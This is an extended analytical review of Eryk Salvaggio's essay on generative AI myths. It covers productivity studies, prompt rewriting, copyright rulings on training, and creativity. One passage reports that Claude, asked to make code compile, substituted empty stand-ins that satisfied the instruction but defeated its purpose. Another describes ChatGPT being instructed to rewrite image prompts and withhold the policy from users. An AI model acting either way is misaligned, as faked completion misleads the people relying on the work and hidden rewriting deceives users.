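# Eryk Salvaggio's "Challenging the Myths of Generative AI"

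## The essay and what it means by a myth

*Challenging The Myths of Generative AI* is an essay by Eryk Salvaggio, an American artist and researcher who works with AI systems and writes critically about them. It appeared on 29 August 2024 in Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and public policy. The essay is about generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code from patterns in their training data. Salvaggio picks out six ideas that shape how people understand these systems and calls them myths. He uses that word in more than one sense, and whether his claims hold depends a good deal on which sense he means.

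Salvaggio came to the subject through art. In Pondering AI's *AI Myths and Mythos with Eryk Salvaggio*, a podcast interview, he recalls discovering internet art as a teenager in the 1990s, while looking online for news of his favourite band. According to the biography on his website, *Eryk Salvaggio*, he worked with the Swiss government in San Francisco from 2016 to 2020, researching new technology including language and image models, and advised the Siegel Family Endowment, a philanthropy, from 2022 to 2025. He began a doctorate in digital humanities at Cambridge in 2025, after the essay, according to Gates Cambridge's profile, *Eryk Salvaggio*, and held a fellowship at Tech Policy Press the same year. His art depends on misusing image generators. He asks them for pictures of pure noise, which the early ones could not make, and works with the swirls of colour they produce instead.

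Salvaggio is writing for journalists, researchers, policymakers and artists, and he thinks critics of AI need the warning too. In *The Stubborn Myths of Generative AI*, the issue of his newsletter Cybernetic Forests that announced the essay, he wrote about assumptions that steer conversations off course even among people who know the shorthand is faulty.

### The systems and the quarrel over them

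A large language model (LLM) predicts text. During training, software feeds it an enormous amount of writing, called the training data, much of it copied from the web. The model predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and the software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right continuation a little more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. To use the finished model, someone types a prompt, such as a question or an instruction. The model gives a probability to each possible next fragment, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Companies train chatbots further to make their answers more useful.

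A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, software adds random noise to captioned images until only noise remains, and adjusts the model until it can reverse the process step by step. To make a new image, the model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt.

Salvaggio's view of what these systems do draws heavily on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" means involving chance. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to meaning. It argues that a language joins forms to meanings, but the training text contains only the forms. On this account, the output seems coherent because readers assume that somebody meant something by such fluent language.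 Much of the paper concerns harms: the energy used in training, web text that over-represents dominant views, datasets too large for anyone to document, and generated text that nobody vouches for as true. People disagree about whether the parrot description fits the systems of 2026.

The paper became a landmark of AI ethics, partly because of what happened to Gebru. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired her, a co-director of its ethics team, for refusing to withdraw her name from the paper. People in AI ethics tend to focus on present harms, who holds power, and who is accountable for its use. People in AI safety worry more about dangers from increasingly capable systems, up to the loss of human control. The fields overlap, and people in both may want independent testing of models. Salvaggio writes from the ethics side, and in the 2024 essay he puts "AI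 safety" in quotation marks.

### From metaphor to policy

Salvaggio begins by saying that the digital world, apart from data centres and cables, exists mostly in people's imagination. A new technology therefore needs simple metaphors to spread, and simple metaphors leave things out. The companies selling generative AI have supplied most of its metaphors. Their founders and boards believe in certain stories, or at least invest in them, and reward the communications staff who repeat them. The public and lawmakers then draw conclusions from these stories. For example, if people believe a model learns as a student does, a law that keeps it away from books and pictures starts to look unjust. Salvaggio thinks AI companies benefit from that inference.

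None of this requires bad faith. On Pondering AI, Salvaggio gave a more forgiving account of where the myths come from. Engineers use narrow shorthand that helps them build a product but misleads people who are deciding whether to use it. The two accounts are compatible, but they would call for somewhat different responses, since better translation would help with engineers' shorthand but do little about a sales pitch.

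Salvaggio consulted Daniel Stone, director of the firm Diffusion.Au and a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, about the link between metaphor and power. Stone told him that myths and metaphors "are about power", because people take from them an idea of who has it, who should have it and what it is for. For a talk that month, *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), Stone sorted the metaphors in about 300,000 words on AI from politicians, civil servants, companies, advocates, academics and the public in the EU, the UK and the US. Industry speakers very consistently described AI as a race, while advocates and academics used a jumble of metaphors. The race metaphor implies that there is a prize everybody is supposed to want and that the competition has already started, which leaves room to discuss rules against cheating but hardly any to ask whether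 to compete at all.

American officials have adopted that image. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they came to see a contest with China to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any task at least as well as a person, and how policy settled on restricting China's supply of chips. The case fits Salvaggio's argument but doesn't prove it, because the United States and China were rivals before anyone spoke of an AI race, and some of the policy might have followed without the metaphor.

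Experiments could separate the two, but the results so far are mixed. Stone likes to cite a Stanford study in which about 500 people read crime reports with identical statistics. Readers leaned towards police and prisons when the report described crime as a beast preying on the city, and towards social reform when it described crime as a virus. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test for AI in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They asked 815 Americans similar questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Most of the packets explained either language models or recommendation systems, and each of these came in two versions with the same content. In these packets, people read either that nobody fully understands how the models "think" or that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The questions covered responsibility for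 harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

The wording made little or no difference to people's answers. A separate group of 97 read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially, so the method could detect a change. This counts against any strong version of the essay's premise, in which a loaded word is enough to change a reader's mind. It is weaker evidence against the version Salvaggio needs, which concerns years of repetition, because the participants had already lived through those years, whichever packet they read. Hou and colleagues also varied only human-like wording, which has little to do with productivity or scale. Still, their result suggests that explicit argument changes people's views more readily than vocabulary does, and Salvaggio's case looks strongest where someone has built an argument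 on the metaphor, as in the claim that a model has a right to learn.

### Six myths, two meanings

Salvaggio sorts the six myths into three groups. The control myths are productivity, the idea that automating a task saves time worth saving, and the prompt, the idea that users direct the system by what they type. The intelligence myths are learning, which likens training to a person's education, and creativity, which treats making a picture or text as the whole creative process. The futurist myths are scaling, the belief that more data and bigger models will fix current faults, and emergence, the belief that large models acquire abilities nobody could have predicted from small ones.

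Salvaggio says there are other myths, and has since written about AGI and the "black box" as myths too. Inevitability is not on his list, but it is an assumption behind the futurist group, where he objects to people who dismiss today's problems because they think the future is bound to solve them. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that talk of AGI lends AI a "veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

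Much of the essay reads as a list of corrections. If the prompt myth were accurate, Salvaggio writes, people would not spend hours honing their prompts. He rejects the common statement that AI learns from what it finds online, answering that companies collect the material and build models from it for profit. He says lawmakers should not buy into "corporate fiction". In these passages, a myth is a common but false belief. But that definition does not fit the title of his last section, "More Rigorous Myths", or his description of human education as resting on a "pro-social myth", which he plainly approves of.

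Two years later, Salvaggio explained the other meaning in Cybernetic Forests' *A Critical Vocabulary FOR Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 glossary on his own website. He takes the term "myth" from the French critic Roland Barthes, for whom it is an extra layer of meaning on top of what a word or thing already means. He says he does not use it to judge whether something is true or false. Air travel is a myth in this sense if people associate it with modernity, even though planes really do fly. The problem arises when people mistake the extra layer for reality. Salvaggio sees little harm in saying that a machine learns from data, but a great deal in concluding that a company may therefore enrol a model at a university, record the lectures and build a competing product from them.

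The word "productivity" shows how much the two meanings can differ. Suppose ten writers produce 100 reports a week, and then five of them use an AI tool to produce 100 equally good reports a week. Output per writer has doubled, so it is true that AI raised productivity. But the word also suggests progress and a better life, which output per writer doesn't measure. The other five writers may have found better jobs or none, and the gain may have gone to wages or to shareholders.

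A critic who wanted to show that the productivity myth is false would need to measure output and time with and without the tool, at equal quality, and a good study showing real gains would refute the critic. To show that it is a myth in Barthes's sense, the critic would need evidence that people infer general benefit from the word "productivity" and that pay, employment or public services don't improve as a result. A study of office speed wouldn't test either claim. The second meaning is more defensible, but it can tempt a writer to assert that AI doesn't save time and then, when the data contradict this, reply that truth was never the issue. Salvaggio's glossary avoids this by saying explicitly that no one needs to believe the productivity claim is false, but the 2024 essay is less careful about the distinction.

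Data & Society, a research institute in New York, uses "myth" in the plainer sense. Its series *Myths of AI* (2025) aims to counter specific myths with empirical evidence. In *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency*, Chen (2025) disputes the belief that AI would let the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, find fraud, cut waste and automate federal jobs. Other briefs address a ban on state regulation of AI and the idea that data centres bring prosperity. These narrower claims are easier to check than Salvaggio's, but the briefs cover less ground, and a reader could accept all of them and still think of a model as a student.

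### The remedy

Salvaggio wants people to use better metaphors, not to give up metaphor, which would be hopeless. He also wants readers to demand stronger evidence whenever they meet one of the six myths, even at the risk of seeming to misunderstand the technology. He recommends the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, among other organizations. Its brief *Analogies for AI policymaking* offers alternative analogies for officials who need a quick way to think about automated systems, and these show what better metaphors might look like in practice.

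Salvaggio ends with a warning about statements of AI ethics. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of guidelines, including 19 from private companies and 18 from government agencies, and found eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, sustainability in 14 and solidarity in 6, and no principle appeared in all of them. Salvaggio repeats ten of the eleven, leaving out dignity, and remarks that the vocabulary had hardly changed by 2024. He still thinks values are useful, but he worries that a statement can be full of good principles and still accept the industry's picture of the technology, in which case he thinks it does harm.

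He names no statement that does this, but the review includes a few possible examples. Jobin and colleagues noted that the guidelines rarely define responsibility, and that their writers disagree over whether AI itself should be held accountable in a human-like way or only people should. A guideline that holds AI accountable in this way assumes from the start that AI is comparable to a human mind. Another guideline calls for trust in AI so that the technology can "fulfill its world changing potential", which presents a sales pitch as a principle. These are only two or three documents out of 84, so they show that this happens but not how often.

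### Reception

The response to the essay was friendly and mostly brief. Salvaggio listed it in Cybernetic Forests' *Things I Read in 2024* (2024) among three pieces whose circulation had delighted him. The blogger at onfocus quoted the passage on learning and wanted to quote the rest. EduGeek Journal, a blog on education technology, welcomed the essay as a break with the hype and pointed out that Salvaggio uses AI himself. Kimberly Nevala, the host of Pondering AI, called it "fairly seminal". There is no known rebuttal of the essay itself, and the serious objections come from the wider debate.

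In *Anti-anti-AI sentiment*, the writer Doug Belshaw commended a piece by the journalist Casey Newton and complained that much hostility to AI comes from people who have barely used a language model, and that critics overlook how much more honest and helpful chatbots have become. The first complaint does not apply to Salvaggio, who has worked with these systems for years. The second does apply wherever he uses "myth" to mean a false belief, because a claim about what models cannot do may be right in August 2024 and wrong two years later. It has less force against myths in Barthes's sense. People may be readier to treat a better model as a student or an artist, but the improvement does not settle whether they should.

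## Control myths: productivity and the prompt

The output of generative AI is partly random, which makes it awkward to sell. Salvaggio observes that people pay for reliable systems, so marketing stresses what users can do with generative AI and plays down its inconsistency. He calls the resulting ideas control myths. Since he wrote, more evidence has emerged about the productivity myth than about the others, and some of it goes against his argument.

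Salvaggio's main example is "Dear Sydney", an advertisement that Google ran during the 2024 Paris Olympics. In it, a father asks Google's chatbot, Gemini, to help his young daughter write to the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Many viewers were appalled that anyone would hand a child's fan letter to a machine, and Google dropped the advertisement from its Olympic rotation after a week, according to Webster (2024), in *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt*. Google defended the advertisement by saying that Gemini can provide a starting point or an early draft. Salvaggio imagines the daughter telling a therapist about a father who thought Gemini was better suited to expressing her feelings.

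Salvaggio treats Google's "Dear Sydney" advertisement as a promise to free up time, but the father in it turns to AI because he is worried about quality. TVLine's *Google Pulls Controversial 'Dear Sydney' TV Spot* quotes him calling himself "pretty good with words" and saying that "this has to be just right". The example therefore does little to support the claim that AI saves less time than its sellers promise, which has to be tested by measurement. It does illustrate another claim in the essay, that saving time can defeat the purpose of a task.

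### Does AI save time?

The 2024 essay takes most of its evidence on time from a survey by Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Salvaggio quotes it as finding that 96% of executives expected AI to boost productivity, while 77% of employees said it had increased their workload. *From Burnout to Balance* (Monahan and Burlacu, 2024) reports that the survey covered 1,250 executives, 625 full-time employees and 625 freelancers in four English-speaking countries in April and May 2024. The 77% said AI tools had reduced their productivity and added to their workload "in at least one way". For example, 39% spent more time checking AI output and 23% learning the tools. Someone who spent ten minutes checking a draft that had saved two hours could be among the 77%, so the figure can't show whether employees lost time overall.

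Salvaggio's wording leaves out "in at least one way". The same shortened version appears in *Case Study*, where Workplace Intelligence, Upwork's partner in the survey, advertises the press coverage it won. Upwork also had an interest in the result, since its first recommendation to employers was to make more use of freelancers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a later and much better test, a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 programmers and took 246 real tasks from open-source projects the programmers had worked on for five years on average. For each task, they randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took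 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it.

The trial is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a problem for every survey on the subject, including Upwork's. It is a poor guide to current tools because the programmers mostly used models from early 2025, on large projects they already knew very well, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same people.

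Later models probably have made programmers faster. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the range of uncertainty ran from 38% less to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. But the experiment probably missed the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it, and between 30% and 50% said they had held tasks back for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, but it can't say how large the true gain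 is.

AI may increase the speed of work more than its value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians on three questions about the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that people spend some of the time they save on tasks that AI has made easy, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project doesn't much need. Even the lower figures may be too high, since METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

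*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the creator of Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate 535,496 lines of its code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for mistakes in it. Sumner says the new version was already in use. The programmer Willison (2026) supports this in a blog post that reports signs of it in an ordinary installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

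This is a single case with no control group, and Sumner, who estimated that a small team would have needed a year, works for Anthropic. Even if that estimate is five times too high, the saving is very large. The job suited AI unusually well because there was a working program to copy and a test suite with a million checks to catch errors, and most office work has neither. Overall, the evidence no longer supports a general claim that AI fails to save time, at least in programming.

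It is harder to say whether faster tasks make a whole workplace more productive, but Salvaggio has a better argument on this question in *Generative AI's Productivity Myth* (2025) than he had in 2024. He cites a survey of 25,000 workers in Denmark that found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. Up to 90% of users thought they saved time, but the average saving was 2.8% of working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Chatbots also created new tasks for 8.4% of respondents. Salvaggio suspects that some of the saved time comes back as work for other people. If AI writes a memo and nobody thinks the problem through, people still have to talk it through later. He calls this "productivity debt". The Danish figures are consistent with this idea but don't show how common such debt is.

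He goes further and says that gains which bring layoffs or no pay rises are not productivity gains. This makes who benefits part of the definition of productivity. The 2024 essay made the point about distribution more carefully. It cited the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's view that some automation mostly produces inequality, an objection that holds even when the time savings are real.

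National statistics haven't settled whether AI raises productivity. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts growth in American labour productivity at 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% between 2013 and 2019. The think tank doubts that AI is the cause, because the pattern across industries looks more like firms shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at the St. Louis Fed searched about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls and found that AI now accounts for roughly 15% of what companies say about productivity. One of the economists, Serdar Ozkan, suggests that whatever AI makes abundant will probably lose value. The other advertisement Salvaggio discusses, for Salesforce, shows an employee saving time by generating marketing copy. If every competitor can do the same, the firm may gain very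 little from the time saved.

### When saving time defeats the purpose

None of these measurements affects Salvaggio's objection to the letter. Even if Gemini had written an excellent one in a second, the girl would not have worked out what she admires about McLaughlin-Levrone or how to tell her. Salvaggio thinks much other writing also matters partly because somebody had to think to write it.

Salvaggio connects this with the "optimisation fallacy", Monett and Grigorescu's term in *Deconstructing the AI Myth* for the belief that the best way to understand and deal with complex processes and societies is to optimise them by simplifying them and breaking them up. Writing a letter has several purposes, and producing a finished page is the easiest one to check. Their paper is largely about education, where student essays raise the same difficulty.

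The objection applies to some tasks more than others. Hardly anyone would want to spend a year translating Bun for the experience, although Sumner had Claude keep the new code close to the old so that the team could still maintain it. People will also disagree about particular cases. Salvaggio says the advertisement misses what most people want to do with their time, but Webster notes that the research firm System1 gave it 4.4 out of 5.9, a good score for an Olympic advertisement. The backlash shows that many people shared Salvaggio's reaction, but not that most did.

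### The prompt window

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a chat window rather than a box where people could paste text for its LLM to extend. Salvaggio calls this design simple but brilliant. People are used to getting replies from other people in chat windows, so they expect the system to understand what they want and do it.

Newer systems meet that expectation more often, but not always. When Sumner asked Claude to get every part of Bun to compile (turn into a program the computer can run), Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which followed the instruction but defeated its purpose. Sumner had first spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, and he spent much of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process.

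Sometimes the user's words never reach the model. Salvaggio calls this shadow prompting, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 is a clear example. Users typed their requests to ChatGPT, which then wrote the prompt for the image model. Willison (2023) quotes leaked instructions telling ChatGPT not to use the style of artists who had worked in the past 100 years. If a user asked for a harbour in the style of Picasso, ChatGPT had to replace the name with three adjectives, an artistic movement and a medium, so the image model might receive a request for an angular, fragmented, bold harbour, Cubist, in oil paint. If the user asked about this, ChatGPT would say it couldn't refer to the artist, but wouldn't mention the policy.

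The rewriting was sometimes visible. In another post, Willison could read the four prompts, each in a different style, that ChatGPT had written for a picture of a pelican with a monocle. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* describes the rewriting as both a convenience and a way to remove content that broke OpenAI's rules. In *Two Examples of Features*, the blogger dbreunig (2025) counts it among his favourite features because beginners write prompts that are too short and lack detail.

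*As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, by Jahani, Manning and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,891 people each had ten attempts to reproduce a target image. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting. The rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%. This supports Salvaggio's argument about the prompt myth better than anything in his essay, although it applies to people who know exactly what picture they want. Someone with only a vague idea may find the rewriting helpful.

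The essay relies instead on a brainstorming study that Salvaggio admits is limited. He says that people who used a diffusion model became "fixated" on the generated example. The method in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) suggests a slightly different reading. The researchers showed designers an example design, then had them sketch their own ideas using AI images, Google image search or no support. The fixation score counted the features that each sketch shared with the researchers' example, not with the AI's pictures. The score can therefore show whether AI images help people get away from a first idea, but not whether the system controls the user.

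Salvaggio worries most that people will use the prompt window to look up facts. LLMs produce likely text, he writes, and likely text is only sometimes accurate. This fairly describes a model answering from its training alone, but many current systems first use ordinary search software to find web pages and add their text to the model's input. The model then writes an answer that cites those pages. It can still misreport them, but the system has retrieved sources that the reader can check. Salvaggio partly anticipated this in 2024, when he wrote that the more competent companies were adding citations as a hedge.

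In his October 2025 essay, Salvaggio says that even the best reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, made errors on general questions between 51% and 79% of the time. Those rates would rule out using such a model as an encyclopaedia. To support his argument now, he would need the error rate for systems that have been given the right page, which those figures don't measure.

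### Usefulness and the critics

The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans thinks critics have relied on such failings for too long. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, published in early 2026, he complains that left-wing writers call AI autocomplete and consider the question of its abilities closed. He traces the habit to the stochastic parrots paper and to Emily Bender in particular. He replies that learning to predict the next word across an enormous range of text may force a model to build representations of the world, even though the task sounds trivial. He also points out that Bender says a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning "in principle", a claim that no improvement in the models could count against. He regards it as a philosophical position that others repeat as though it were a finding about what the systems can do.

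He expects this to hurt the left politically, since people waiting for a bubble to burst won't prepare for lost jobs. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, agrees from a progressive standpoint that the left risks losing the political battle over AI.

Salvaggio (2026) replies in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*. He accepts that AI is advancing, that agents can write code and keep rewriting it until it works, and that memes about chatbot mistakes don't reflect most users' experience. He calls a system of such agents a "stochastic flock" because it combines language models, or "stochastic parrots", that feed their outputs to one another. But he denies that any of this refutes the critics, since AI threatens jobs only if it works and harms the environment only if people use it. He argues that serious criticism concerns who benefits, who bears the burden and who is responsible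 for the damage, and that these questions become more pressing as people use AI more.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks usefulness settles the argument. It departs less from the older criticism than it seems to, because several of Salvaggio's examples are still failures. A household finance calculator works for the single man who made it but leads a single mother into overdraft fees, and a town's rubbish-collection software sends requests to a spreadsheet that it deletes every night. The flock metaphor may also concede more than he intends. Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock* quotes a commenter who noticed that a flock does things no single bird intends, whereas the parrot metaphor was meant to deny that anything more was going on.

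Bender objected to the opening sentence, "AI technology is advancing." She asked which systems Salvaggio meant by "AI" and how he measured "advancing" given the state of evaluations. She also asked whom he was arguing with, since *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with Alex Hanna, had already raised the same concerns. And if critics should stop "denying" what models can do, she asked what he thought models could do that the "Stochastic Parrots" paper denied. The fullest account of the exchange is Salvaggio's own, in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, which quotes Bender's public posts but gives his view of what went wrong.

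Salvaggio answered that he meant LLMs, especially their move into writing code, and that he was arguing against Kagan-Kans. He had not read the book. He said that models can generate text, code or images, and that people sometimes get what they asked for. He also said that by "advancing" he had meant marketing and the user's experience, so evaluations were irrelevant. This doesn't quite match his article, where he tells readers to expect "true advances in the models". Bender's question about measurement was reasonable, and Salvaggio could have answered it with evidence, since a program that passes its tests is more than a pleasant experience for the user.

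In the same post, Salvaggio says that usefulness and capabilities have "never been the basis of critical arguments", but his own work doesn't support this. In the 2024 essay, he imagines an employee about to lose a job to a tool that writes inaccurate sales copy, and his case against using LLMs for information depends on their getting facts wrong. Four months before "Stochastic Flocks", he opened *Generative AI's Productivity Myth* by saying that people may be using AI, "but that doesn't mean it's useful." Better models weaken those arguments, and he should admit it, but they don't weaken his complaint about shadow prompting. That complaint may even matter more with a good image generator, because a user who likes the picture has little reason to ask what happened to the prompt.

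## Intelligence myths: learning and creativity

AI researchers have long described their systems with words for thinking, such as "learning", "understanding" and "dreaming". Salvaggio objects less to the words than to two copyright arguments that people build on them. The first, which judges have now considered, is that a model should be free to learn from anything a person may read. The second is that a machine that makes pictures should be as free to borrow as an artist is.

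### Does a model learn?

Salvaggio argues that "learning" is a metaphor when applied to AI models. A student has a mind before going to school, whereas a model doesn't exist until training produces it. Saying that a model has learned is like saying that moths have learned the patterns on their wings, which natural selection produced. Salvaggio concludes that a person's freedom to learn doesn't pass to a company just because people use the same word for what happens to its software.

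The first step of Salvaggio's argument is the weakest. A network does exist before training begins. Engineers choose its structure and give its parameters starting values, usually at random, though at that point it can only produce gibberish. On Pondering AI, Salvaggio conceded that there is a "framework" beforehand, but he thought calling the rest learning was almost like saying a child emerges from libraries. This is mostly fair to the first round of training, which gives a model nearly everything it can do. It is less fair to later rounds, when companies train a working model further to follow instructions or write better code, because that model can already use language.

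Salvaggio doesn't need that step. He also says that people value a student's ability to learn because people have intrinsic value, and this would hold however learning worked. If neuroscientists discovered that children's brains adjust their connections exactly as a neural network does, schools would still exist for the children's sake, and a company that wanted to copy a library would have no better claim to it. Someone who thinks models have interests of their own might disagree, but even if a model had a right to read, it is hard to see how that right would pass to the company selling its services.

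This rebuts one argument for free training data but doesn't show that companies need permission. Software copies things for many purposes that nobody calls learning. For example, American courts let Google scan entire library books for a search tool, and their decision didn't depend on comparing the tool to a human reader.

Salvaggio also thinks the learning metaphor hides the data and the people who work on it. Saying that a model simply learns from the web makes data seem abundant and free, and obscures the workers who label and correct it. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit by three authors against Anthropic, illustrates the effort involved. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, spent many millions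 of dollars on printed books, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages. Engineers tested different selections to see which improved the models, and the company prized writing that "an editor would approve of". The court accepted that Anthropic could have managed without books, but only by spending more on alternatives, such as hiring staff writers to produce good examples. The order doesn't describe the labellers' work because the case was about the books.

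### The schoolchildren in court

That lawsuit was Bartz v. Anthropic. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled on whether AI companies may train on books without permission, first in Bartz and two days later in Kadrey v. Meta. American law allows some unauthorised copying as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. A use with a new purpose or character counts as "transformative", which makes a finding of fair use more likely.

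According to the Bartz order, it was the authors who brought up human learning. They argued that training Claude on their books was like using the books to train any person to read and write, so they should be able to stop it. Judge William Alsup used the comparison against them, since authors can't charge people every time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. He later compared Anthropic's models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer". This is a very good example of the learning myth Salvaggio describes, because Anthropic did the copying but the order presents the model as the reader.

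The comparison mattered most in Alsup's analysis of market harm. The authors feared an explosion of competing books, and Alsup replied that this was no different from complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well. But he had other reasons to rule that the training was fair use. He considered it highly transformative, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their work.

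The comparison also did not excuse the piracy. A human reader has to obtain a book lawfully too, and Alsup held that Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement was approved in July 2026.

Judge Vince Chhabria called the comparison to schoolchildren an "inapt analogy" in the Kadrey ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). He reasoned that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He thought training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases. Meta won anyway, in a ruling that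 affects only the thirteen authors who sued, because they had presented no evidence that its models would dilute the market for their books.

Another part of Chhabria's ruling fits Salvaggio's account badly. Law professors supporting the authors argued that a model training on a book is like a person reading one, which would mean that Meta had used the books for their ordinary purpose. Chhabria disagreed, writing that predicting missing words billions or trillions of times "is not how a human reads a book". That difference helped Meta because it made the copying look more transformative.

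In both cases, the authors' side stressed the likeness between models and people, and in Kadrey the company benefited when the judge rejected it. The learning metaphor therefore doesn't always favor the same side in court. Salvaggio assumes that it serves AI companies, and it often does. The Authors Guild says companies frequently argue that training is no different from teaching humans, and the R Street Institute's *Copyright, AI Training, and Innovation* compares training to reading many books to understand grammar and plot.

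A month before these rulings, the US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* had rejected the idea that training is inherently transformative because it resembles human learning. The Office argued that a student can't copy every book in a library and call it fair use, so the argument would fail even for a human. It also argued that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training starts from perfect copies and results in a model that can create at superhuman speed and scale. The library example is a better reply than Salvaggio's because it holds even if training is like human learning, so nobody has to decide what learning is.

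But the Office also thought that training a general model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative", depending on what the model does and how the company deploys it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes in *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* that the Office's report does not bind judges, though they may find it persuasive.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the court upheld a decision against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes (editorial summaries of court opinions) to develop a legal search tool. Ross's tool found existing opinions rather than generating new text. The judges stressed that this was not a generative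 AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

Mills reads the decision more broadly, as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. If other courts adopt that reading, it will matter far more than any comparison with schoolchildren, because Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licence fees as harm. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, describes the question as unsettled in early November. The learning metaphor has clearly influenced one judge's reasoning about market harm, but none of these decisions gives a model or its owner a right to learn.

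### Process and product

Salvaggio says the creativity myth confuses the labour of writing with its product, much as the Gemini advertisement did with the child's letter. It also makes the machine look creative once the product is good enough. On Pondering AI, he mentioned a paper reporting that people preferred AI-generated poems to human ones. This didn't surprise him, since companies design the systems to produce things people like, but he doubted that popularity was the right measure. He said people often listen to a song because they want to hear from someone who has had the same heartbreak.

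For Salvaggio, creativity means looking at what you are doing and finding a way to do it differently, and a person can do that with an AI system. He doesn't conclude that art made with AI is fake, and after decades of hearing what is and isn't art, he is tired of the argument. When he made his noise pictures, the generator ran as usual, and he was the one who saw that the failure was worth keeping. By the same reasoning, typing a prompt doesn't make anyone creative, because the tool can automate the outcome without supplying the thought.

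Photographers have long relied on much the same distinction between themselves and their cameras. Salvaggio's claim about the machine is more doubtful. He writes that a diffusion model can't be creative because it "cannot stray from the process that has been assigned to it" and can combine meanings only by accident. In the podcast, he added that the machine can't re-evaluate its earlier steps to change a meaning to suit its own desire for expression.

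This is a fair description of the procedure, since the software runs through a set number of steps and then stops. But a fixed procedure can produce surprising results, and composers have written good fugues under very strict rules. The claim about re-evaluating steps also fits newer language models poorly, since they can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. The remaining claim, that the software has no desire to express anything, is about motive and can't be tested by counting steps.

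### Rivers and theorems

Another test is to look at the models' outputs, and some of them support Salvaggio. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 requests that people had made to chatbots, each with many possible good answers, and studied more than 70 models. In their main experiment, each model answered 100 of the requests 50 times, with settings that allowed random variation. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the top score. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

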